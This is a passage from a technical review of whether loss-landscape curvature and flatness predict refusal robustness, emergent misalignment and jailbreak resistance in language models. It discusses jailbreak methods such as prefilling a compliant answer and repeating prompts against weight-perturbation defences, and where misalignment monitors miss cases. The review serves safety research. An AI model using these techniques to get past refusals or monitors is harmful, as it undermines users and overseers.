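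The same problem occurs in continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. A standard method, elastic weight consolidation, protects old tasks by penalising changes to weights with high Fisher values. Liu and Chang (2026) explain in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that these values are close to zero when the network is confidently right, so the method treats the weights behind the correct answer as unimportant and protects them poorly.

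Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the output scores when they compute the Fisher values, and report that the network then forgets less. In the toy model, their version of the Fisher value is 0.81 at a 90% refusal rate and 0.998 at 99.9%. It correctly marks the weight as important at both rates, but it still doesn't measure the distance to compliance, which triples between them.

Confidence also affects curvature outside refusals. For a class of image networks, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives a formula for the trace of the Hessian that includes the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability the network gives each answer. With ten classes, that sum is 0.9 when the network gives them equal probability and approaches zero as it becomes certain. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False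 Friend*, showed that networks with large weights and low loss tend to look flat for this reason. Penalising large weights made networks sharper, but they generalised better.

A network can be confident, flat and wrong. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that a small network can fit any set of labels, including random ones, at a point where the top eigenvalue is at most proportional to

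(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

Here n is the number of training examples and γ is the log-odds the network gives to each label. Doubling γ from 10 to 20 lowers this limit about 11,000-fold, even though the network has learned nothing new about the labels. But flatness was informative about generalisation on inputs where the network was uncertain. This suggests measuring the curvature of refusals on borderline requests, where a safe model is less confident, rather than on requests it was trained on.

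A loss of confidence can't explain everything in Llama, however. The error at the output feeds into the gradient of every layer, so that alone would raise the curvature throughout the model. But the middle layers flattened further while the last one sharpened, so fine-tuning must also have changed how strongly the output depends on different layers, or how similar the gradients are from one request to the next. This part of the result supports the idea that something specific happens near the output.

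### Does the damage happen in the last layer?

Guo and colleagues looked for the same change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They converted each layer's activations into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words typical of refusal with those of words typical of compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

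They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to test whether the behaviour transfers too. Copying the last layer's output from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. Copying in the other direction reversed the gap, so compliance scored higher.

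This is weaker evidence than it seems. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so copying that layer's output copies almost the whole result, wherever in the model the change began. If fine-tuning had left those two parts untouched, the figure would have been exactly 100%. The results for earlier layers are more informative. The effect of patching grew with depth, which suggests that late layers matter. But the patches covered only one position in the text, so later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at all the other positions.

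Llama also lost more general ability than a purely local fault would suggest. Just 25 steps of training on those 100 Alpaca examples cut the ordinary model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The heavily safety-trained version fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Qwen lost only about 5 points, so its damage was more selective.

Refusals are easy to restore, which is better evidence that the model retains its ability to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without more training, making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the heavily safety-trained Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the lightly safety-trained version.

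Guo and colleagues don't report whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests, an obvious risk of training only on refusals. Their ability tests use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which may not reveal such refusals. Scores on one test, BoolQ, did fall by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen when the team repaired the heavily safety-trained models after 5,000 examples.

### Do the gradients have to conflict?

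A competing explanation is that some harmless examples have gradients that directly oppose refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking the Alpaca examples with two published methods and fine-tuning Llama on the 100 that should conflict least with refusals.

| Version of Llama | Random 100 | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
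| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples lowered the attack success rate in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points, but it never fell below 52%. The researchers conclude that conflicting gradients make the collapse worse but are not necessary for it.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, apart from the exception in the bottom right of the table. The second half depends on whether the selected examples were free of conflict with refusals. Method 1 ranks examples by how closely their gradients match those of openly harmful answers, and doesn't take refusals into account. He et al. had already found that such a ranking can fail badly. The lowest-ranked examples in Alpaca may still conflict with refusals, only less than the others do. A direct test would be to measure the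 dot product between each example's gradient and the gradient of the refusal loss, and keep only the examples whose training step should leave refusals unchanged or strengthen them.

### Sharp, flat or unchanged

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning changes the curvature of refusals. The researchers varied the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model along two directions derived from gradients, and computed the loss at 400 points before and after harmless fine-tuning. They reported a "structural difference" of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. A second comparison, with LoRA, gave 12.79% and 71.98%.

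The structural difference is (1 − |r|) × 100%, where r is the correlation between the curvatures of the two surfaces at matching points. Correlation ignores scale, so if fine-tuning made the surface 100 times flatter at every point, the structural difference would be 0%. Turning the surface upside down would also give 0%, because the formula drops the sign of r. A change in one layer's matrix may also hardly show when the weights in every layer move together.

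The loss also differs in that it measures how well the model predicts harmful text, which is a poor indicator of whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the average loss on harmful content only from 8.54 to 8.09, but raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%. The landscape of this loss is therefore a poor source of warning that a model is refusing less often.

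Those losses are also strangely high. The reported loss for Llama 2 on harmful content is 11.35, while guessing at random among its 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token. Language models predict ordinary English far better than random guessing does, so the calculation may have included something besides the text, such as the padding that fills out short examples.

The repair method in the same work does make good use of curvature. It raises the loss on harmful content mainly along directions in which the loss on the user's task is flat, by computing

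Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where H approximates the Hessian of the task loss. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned with LoRA, this cut harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% with little change in ability. Climbing the slope of the harmful loss without using curvature left them at 24.5% and damaged the model's reasoning. The repair was incomplete, though. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the repaired model went along with 63.0% of requests, compared with 47.4% for the original.

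Springer and colleagues describe the directions that matter for safety as sharp. They never measured a model before and after safety training, so they mean sharp compared with other directions in the same finished model. Guo and colleagues mean flat compared with an earlier version of the model, and both descriptions can be true of the same model. For example, if safety training lowers a model's three largest eigenvalues from 1,000, 10 and 1 to 10, 0.1 and 0.01, the model becomes a hundred times flatter, but the top direction still accounts for 98.9% of the curvature in these three directions.

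| | Guo and colleagues | *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss computed on | GPT-4o's refusals | Harmful text | Safe answers from BeaverTails |
| Comparison | Before and after safety training, and after fine-tuning | Before and after fine-tuning | Directions within one model |
| Weights | One matrix at a time | Attention and feed-forward layers together | One compressed matrix at a time |
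| Scale of curvature | Kept | Ignored | Kept, but not compared between versions |
| Finding | Flatter after safety training, then sharper in the last layer | Almost unchanged | A few sharp directions |

How researchers compute the Fisher matrix may also matter. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), continual learning researchers rarely describe their method, and the most common one is an even cruder approximation than the empirical Fisher.

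A fairer test of whether flatter models are safer would measure the true Fisher at all three stages, on harmful requests the model has never seen, and report the probability of refusal beside each value. It would also need many safety-trained models instead of one. If curvature predicted which models lost their refusals after the same fine-tuning, even among those that started with the same refusal probability, it would give developers information that the refusal probability does not.

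## Can geometry predict emergent misalignment?

A model can become broadly misaligned and still refuse almost every request it should refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared both with the original.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongReject) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
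| Accuracy on a deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Alignment score on 240 sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also ran StrongReject on misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and found no strong signal. Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests can occur together. For example, Springer and colleagues found that their small models complied with more harmful requests after training on bad medical advice. But they tested their overlap score only against harmful requests, so nobody knows whether it would flag a model that refuses those requests but gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

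A curvature measure also needs a loss, and emergent misalignment has no obvious one. For a harmful request, the target can be a refusal, but a prompt like "I feel bored" has many good replies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* solves this by using fixed pairs of answers to each question, one misaligned and one aligned. Its margin M is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, averaged over the questions. Unlike the percentage of answers a judge labels misaligned, M has a gradient and a Hessian.

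### A spike and a turn

In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues describe two signals that accompanied the transition: a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steep the training loss is, and a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights.

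To measure the turn at step t, one takes the adapter's weights v at that step, five steps earlier and five steps later, and computes

cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎).

The result is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. It relates to curvature because a path that follows the gradient g in tiny steps turns only if Hg points in a different direction from g.

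Noise can produce the same reading even when the weights haven't changed direction. Suppose the weights move a steady distance d per step in one direction, plus random jitter of length s. The cosine is then about −1/(1 + s²/(5d²)), which is −0.83 if s equals d and −0.17 if s is five times d. So a run that slows down while the jitter stays the same can look like one that changes direction. The cosine for step t also can't be computed until step t + 5.

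Rao and colleagues looked for both signals in a longer experiment. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training had three phases, which used either risky, safe and then risky answers, or safe, risky and then safe ones. They used both a rank-1 adapter and a larger set of rank-32 adapters, and measured misalignment with 50 answers to each of eight questions.

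The model became misaligned, but the signals were unreliable. Apart from jumps where the data changed, the gradient norm had only one clear peak, near step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious. The rank-1 adapter's direction turned suddenly at step 200 of the first phase, but this turn did not correlate with the misalignment rate, and the later phases had no sudden turn. The direction kept oscillating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

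This is good evidence against using either signal as a general alarm, but weaker evidence against the original claim. Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the rank-1 run with a misalignment curve they label as coming from the rank-32 run. Their later phases also start from an already trained adapter, whereas the original claim concerned a fresh one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also objects that they report the cosines without a chance baseline. Both unusual readings came at step 200 of the first phase, so they may be a weaker version of what Turner and colleagues saw. Even then, the timing would be poor, because misaligned answers jumped as soon as training on risky advice began.

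The experiment also shows that the behaviour geometry is supposed to predict is easy to misread. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model and protect it from later risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A geometric signal fitted to the first results might have detected answer length rather than misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard benchmark also substantially changes the measured misalignment.

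### Shared directions in weight space

If every harmful dataset pushed the weights in the same few directions, a developer could learn those directions from known cases and check new fine-tunes against them. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that harmful fine-tuning tasks converge on a shared set of weight directions. However, Arturi and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code at that size.

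*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measures the curvature along such directions to test the theory that misalignment is easy to learn because it lies along a flat direction, where training can move the weights without raising the loss. The study extracted eight directions from the weight changes in three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. It then fitted an exponent to the growth of a behavioural loss along each direction. The exponent is 2 for an ordinary bowl and higher for a flat, or degenerate, direction. The result was 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions, and the method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat case.

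So the directions were not flat. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of a matched random set, and most of it was in a few of the eight directions. But the study did not extract directions from a harmless fine-tune for comparison, and those might be just as sharp, because gradient descent favours steep directions whatever the data. For example, with the loss ½(100a² + b²), the first step from a = 1, b = 1 follows a direction with a curvature of 99.99, while random directions average 50.5.

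The study also fine-tuned the model while preventing its weights from moving along the eight directions. This reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nearly all the misalignment therefore developed through other weight changes, and a monitor that tracked only these directions would have missed it.

The sharing extends to individual attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on the same three kinds of advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas three random sets of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model.

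| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effect is large and causal. The result suggests which parts of the model to watch, but it doesn't show that the weights in those heads moved in the same direction or that curvature there was unusual.

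Shared directions or heads could help screen later fine-tunes of the same base model. They couldn't provide a first warning, because researchers have to produce misaligned models to find them, and each new base model would need its own set. The evidence is also limited because the three datasets are similar. The same team used language models to write all three, and all three consist of bad advice, so some of the overlap may come from their common style.

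### A forecast from the first step

One forecast does come before training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* computes the first step the Adam optimiser would take on a dataset, then takes the dot product of that step with the gradient of M for each test question. A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. The method uses only gradients, much like He and colleagues' ranking of training examples.

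The study compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as material for a security course, which had caused little misalignment in earlier work. The first training step on plain insecure code pushed the model harder towards misalignment on 69% of the question groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared.

That shared push makes the score hard to use as a warning. The cosine between the first step and the gradient of M was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. A threshold that caught the insecure code would therefore also have flagged the chat. The first step did predict which questions would change most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between forecast and outcome up to step 375, but much of this reflects how easily each question's margin moves under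 any fine-tuning. Few of the actual answers were misaligned (1.8% to 5.2% after plain insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version), so there was little to predict.

### Equal loss, different alignment

Sharpness would be most useful if two training runs could fit the same data equally well but end up differently aligned. Researchers could then check whether the better-aligned run had reached a flatter minimum. Zhang and colleagues looked for such runs by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules.

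The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in score. The gap was about 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful topics and 4 points on 200 everyday questions. Most of the original gap was noise from having too few questions.

The search found only small differences in alignment between schedules, which leaves little for sharpness to explain in this setting but doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, which they list as future work, and they note in their slides that the schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima. On the everyday questions, the correlation between loss and alignment was only 0.51, so loss accounted for about a quarter of the variation in alignment between schedules.

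Changing the optimiser has a much larger effect. *Evil Spectra*, which compared several Qwen3 models, optimisers, datasets and batch sizes, found that misalignment rates varied sevenfold between optimisers. Each optimiser had its own curve of alignment against loss, while batch size and learning rate seemed to affect alignment only through the final loss. Adam concentrated the LoRA update in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly and left the model better aligned. The schedule search had failed to find a geometric difference like this between runs with similar losses. However, this difference is in the shape of the weight update, which can be computed without knowing the curvature of the loss.

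### What simpler predictors can do

Some questions get far more misaligned answers than others, and the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which. Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on each test question, measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from these measurements. The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation across held-out questions. The typical error fell from about 24–26 points to 16–21 points.

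Fitting the regression, though, required scores from the fine-tuned model. The regression can extend results from some questions to others, but a developer can't use it before training to predict whether the model will become misaligned. It does set a standard for a curvature measure meant to identify vulnerable questions.

*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* points to predictors that need no access to the weights. Misalignment appeared more readily when training and test prompts had similar functional structure and when the prompts left more room for coherent harmful answers.

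Training loss predicts misalignment well in some comparisons and badly in others. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment rose roughly in line with the fall in the logarithm of the loss. But a model also reaches a low loss on harmless data, so we can't use loss to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They fitted monitors on four datasets, including one of school maths, and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

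| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |

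The trait directions are differences between the model's activations under opposite system prompts, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, the monitor measures how far the average activation has moved along them. With seven random directions instead, the monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. The choice of regression matters too, and Nghiem and colleagues made the random forest their main example after seeing the test results for all three regressions.

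They also ran the control that most geometric studies lack. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to match each dangerous one in a set of questions about extreme sports, then trained the models on the safe and dangerous answers separately. For two of the models, the safe answers moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous ones did. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

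Still, the method monitors for danger rather than forecasting it. Of 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous; if one in 100 were, only about a third of the alarms would be correct. The monitor also needs refitting for new settings. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it, and then missed 16.4%.

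### Stopping before it happens

Developers may not need to forecast misalignment if they can avoid it with little loss of task learning. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice. Two models became misaligned both times, and three others did once. In five of these seven misaligned runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without detectable misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment had learned 75% and 87%.

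"Without detectable misalignment" here means that the difference from a model trained on secure code was not statistically significant, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Finding the checkpoint also requires behavioural tests. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints are unavailable, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

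Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of training, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task without a drop in alignment scores. This result is partly a matter of definition, because a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice has already learned something that an alignment test penalises.

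Studies disagree on whether model size predicts emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of misalignment from insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. They warn that the first figure may be due to a couple of very large models. *Evil Spectra* found that size had a negligible effect across 12 models with 1 to 235 billion weights, all trained with Adam.

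### What curvature would have to add

A curvature measure is promising for cases like DeepSeek-V3.1, where misalignment appears only once the model has nearly mastered its task, because the first training step can't reveal it. There is also direct evidence that the training path changes direction. The finished weight changes of the three bad-advice models point towards misalignment only one-fifth to one-seventh as strongly as a first step on insecure code does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does not measure what happens in between.

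The expansion used for refusals gives a way to test this. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and H_M is the Hessian of the margin M, then after training time t the margin has changed by about

−t ∇M·g + ½t² (∇M·Hg + gᵀH_M g).

The first term is the slope forecast, adapted to plain gradient descent. The terms in brackets add the effect of curvature. Hg describes how the path bends, and H_M describes how the margin curves. Computing them takes about four more gradients. Suppose two datasets both have a slope term of 0.02t, and the brackets come to 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. At t = 0.1, the margin has risen by 0.002 for the first and 0.003 for the second, a difference that is hard to detect. At t = 2, it has risen by 0.04 and 0.44.

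This formula is a deduction, and it may fail well before the end of a real run, especially with Adam. Late misalignment may also have a more ordinary explanation. If misalignment rises by a fixed amount each time the loss halves, it will keep rising after the model has visibly mastered the task, because the loss can still halve several times.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning one base model on many pairs of datasets, with the same optimiser and learning rate throughout. In each pair, one dataset would give dangerous answers and the other safe answers to the same questions. The researchers would have to record the forecast before training. Curvature would be useful if it ranked the dangerous datasets above the safe ones more reliably than slope alone, or if it predicted which of two runs with the same training loss would be more misaligned.

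## Does flatness in the weights protect against jailbreaks?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a jailbreak changes only the prompt, but in a very simple model the two can have the same effect. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are wx, where w is a weight and x is how harmful the request looks to the model. With w = 4 and x = 1, the model refuses 98% of the time. Rewording the request so that x falls to 0.25 lowers the refusal rate to 73%, and so does cutting w to 1. If the refusal rate stays high under every weight change of that size, it also stays high under the rewording.

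In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from the same identity for linear models but warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks.

### From prompts to weights through the embedding layer

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to the first layer of a language model, an embedding matrix with one column of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If an attacker replaces the token "film" with "movie" throughout a prompt, the next layer receives the same vectors as if the prompt were unchanged and the "movie" column had been copied over the "film" column. So a model that keeps refusing under every weight change of that size should also keep refusing after the replacement.

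They turn this into a bound which, like their guarantee for fine-tuning, covers the average score of noisy copies of the model and not the model itself. Let σ be the noise per weight and p the copies' average safety score on a request. After the attacker replaces some tokens, the average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. D combines the distances between the old and new columns, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. A wider basin allows a larger σ, which makes the same replacement less damaging. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that widening basins would protect models against jailbreaks as well as fine-tuning.

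Chen and colleagues call this a heuristic analysis, and it leaves out most real attacks. The bound covers only replacements, but many jailbreaks add text to a request. They say it doesn't extend to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens, or that use random capital letters to change how words are split into tokens. Even a replacement doesn't always match a weight change. If the attacker replaces only one of three occurrences of "film", no change to the "film" column has the same effect. The match also fails if the model writes "film" in its answer, because it would then read that word back through the altered column.

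Chen and colleagues also use the argument in reverse to explain why jailbreaks are so easy to find. If a small change to the embedding matrix breaks the model's refusals, some small change to the input must break them too. But the changed input may be a point between the embeddings of "film" and "movie" that matches no token, and a typed prompt can contain only tokens. This argument seems more convincing for models that accept images, since an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts.

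### How small the guarantee is

For a single harmful request, the bound is useful only if it guarantees a safety score above 0.5, which requires D to be less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Chen and colleagues report a basin with σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. With p at 0.9, the guarantee ends once D reaches 0.0038.

Qwen2.5-7B represents each token by 3,584 numbers, so noise of 0.003 per number moves a token's vector by about 0.18. The bound therefore covers only replacements about 47 times smaller than the noise the model already tolerates. More testing wouldn't help much. If 100,000 noisy copies all refused a request, p would be at least 0.99995 with 99% confidence, and the limit on D would rise to 0.012, still only a fifteenth of the distance the noise moves the vector.

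Some pairs of tokens are very close together. Chen and colleagues mention words with and without a leading space, some punctuation marks and some special tokens. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of replacements have a negligible effect. This is unavoidable because a model has to respond differently to different words.

Chen and colleagues conclude elsewhere that larger models resist jailbreaks better, but they infer this from basin width and don't support it with attack success rates.

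### Old jailbreaks on new weights

Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on copies of Llama 2 and Vicuna with randomly changed weights. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and had been produced by earlier attacks on the same models. For both models, they found slightly changed copies that resisted the prompts much better than the original did.

The Llama 2 result is based on six prompts, four of which jailbroke the original model. This gives an attack success rate of 66.67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 96%. Each prompt that stops working lowers the rate by about 17 percentage points.

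The main problem is that the attackers had selected these prompts because they worked on the original weights, and a larger sample would not solve it. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 prompts on a model and 10 succeed, and that a second model is just as easy to jailbreak, but success on it is unrelated to success on the first. On average, only 0.1 of those 10 prompts would work on the second model, so it would look almost immune, even though about 10 of the full 1,000 would succeed. A slightly perturbed copy resembles the original much more closely, so more of the old prompts should keep working, but the selection would still make the copy look harder to jailbreak than it is.

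The result is also an odd argument for flatness, because the jailbreak prompts stop working precisely when the behaviour they produce is sensitive to changes in the weights. If that behaviour were flat in the weights, the prompts would keep working. A model could refuse plain harmful requests across a wide basin and still be easy to jailbreak with new prompts, even if any given jailbreak works only in a narrow region of the weights.

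Peng and colleagues suggest perturbing the weights before generating each answer as a simple defence. They add that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on the original and several perturbed copies at once. Repeating the same prompt might also be enough. If a prompt works on 10% of perturbed copies and each attempt draws a new copy, an attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

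### What image classifiers showed

Researchers had already dealt with outdated attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied classifiers trained on such images. They measured the "robust loss", the loss after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each image. To measure its flatness, they perturbed the weights and created new adversarial examples for each perturbed copy of the classifier, because reusing the old ones would underestimate the loss.

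Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, classifiers with a flatter robust loss were clearly more robust on test images. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with worst-case ones. This is probably the best evidence that flatness and resistance to attack are related, although it is a correlation between models trained in different ways. Walter and colleagues also cite studies in which sharpness-aware training made classifiers more robust even without adversarial examples in the training data.

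Whether flatness correlates with robustness depends on which loss one measures. Stutz and colleagues say one can't expect a correlation for the ordinary loss, measured on unaltered images. They also found no correlation between the top Hessian eigenvalue and robustness. In one network this eigenvalue was 1,990, and rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

The equivalent for a language model would be the flatness of the refusal loss under attack, measured with a new attack on every perturbed copy. This would take a huge amount of computation, because a VISAGE score requires about 4,800 answers and each would become a separate attack. Running 4,800 attacks would already give a developer a good idea of how easy the model is to jailbreak.

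### Flat and wrong

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) found adversarial examples in very flat regions. They attacked four kinds of image classifier step by step and measured the sharpness of the loss on the altered image at each step. They used relative sharpness in the last layer, which is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the trace of its Hessian. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, while the classifiers were undecided, then fell almost to zero as they became confident in the wrong label, even though the loss kept rising.

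The trace shrinks towards zero whenever the classifier is certain of a label, even if the label is wrong. The curvature of refusals similarly falls when a model refuses confidently.

Adversarial training moved the flat region further away but didn't remove it. The most heavily trained classifiers stayed in sharp regions throughout a moderate attack, but a stronger attack reached flat regions again. So under a moderate attack, the more robust classifiers could be sharper.

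In their 2025 work, Walter and colleagues prove that flatness does give some protection close to the original image. If an attacker changes the image by at most δ, the loss rises by at most

δ²L²κ / 2r² + δ³kmL⁶ / 24r³.

Here κ is relative sharpness, L limits how fast the features can change as the image changes, r is the minimum length of the feature vector, and k and m are the numbers of labels and features. A perfectly flat classifier has κ = 0, which removes only the first term. With ten labels, 512 features and L = r = 1, the bound at δ = 0.22 then still allows the loss to rise by 2.3, which is enough to change the label. With L = 10, it allows the same rise at δ = 0.0022. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound to be tight, but it explains why flattening a classifier eventually stops extending the guarantee.

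In another experiment, multiplying the weights of a classifier's last layer by up to 50 flattened it without retraining. Along the path of a weak attack, the loss of the flattest version stayed almost constant and then rose sharply. The multiplication scales the output scores without changing the ranking of the labels, so an image that fools the original also fools every flattened version.

A toy model of refusal shows how the same problems could affect language models. Let the log-odds of refusal be 4x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is how harmful the request looks and x₂ is how unusual its wording is. A plain harmful request has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the attack sets x₂ to 1.

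| w₂ | Refusal, plain request | Top eigenvalue, plain | Refusal, attacked | Top eigenvalue, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.018 | 98% | 0.035 |
| −5 | 98% | 0.018 | 27% | 0.39 |
| −20 | 98% | 0.018 | about 0% | 0.0000002 |

On plain requests, the three models have identical curvature because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is zero. Their basins would also look identical if measured by randomly changing the weights. On attacked requests, the half-broken model is the sharpest, as someone who thinks flatness protects against jailbreaks would predict, but the completely broken model is by far the flattest.

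### Three language models under attack

*The Uncanny Valley* includes a small experiment on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, each with about 7 billion weights. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and ran an optimiser for 100 steps to find text that would make each model begin a compliant answer. Sharpness around Vicuna's attacked prompts rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker in Guanaco, and Llama 2's prompts stayed in fairly sharp regions. Still, every model had some prompts that showed the rise and fall. Walter and colleagues suspect the attacks were too weak to reach the flat regions, partly because text can't change by tiny amounts.

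This experiment tracks sharpness during an attack and doesn't test whether the model that was flattest beforehand was the hardest to jailbreak. It also measures sharpness only in the last layer. For simple image networks, Walter and colleagues show that a flat last layer makes the earlier layers flat too, but they note that this doesn't hold for transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

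Walter and colleagues suggest using sharpness to detect attacks, by looking for unusually sharp prompts to language models and unusually flat images given to image classifiers. A detector for sharp prompts would miss any jailbreak strong enough to reach a flat region, while a detector for flat prompts might flag ordinary requests that the model answers with confidence.

### Measuring slopes around a prompt

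A different kind of detector keeps the weights fixed and measures how the model's behaviour changes as the prompt's embeddings move. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define "refusal loss" as the probability that the model does not refuse a prompt. (Elsewhere in this field, the term usually means the negative log-probability of a refusal.) They plotted this loss around harmless and malicious prompts and found it steeper around the malicious ones.

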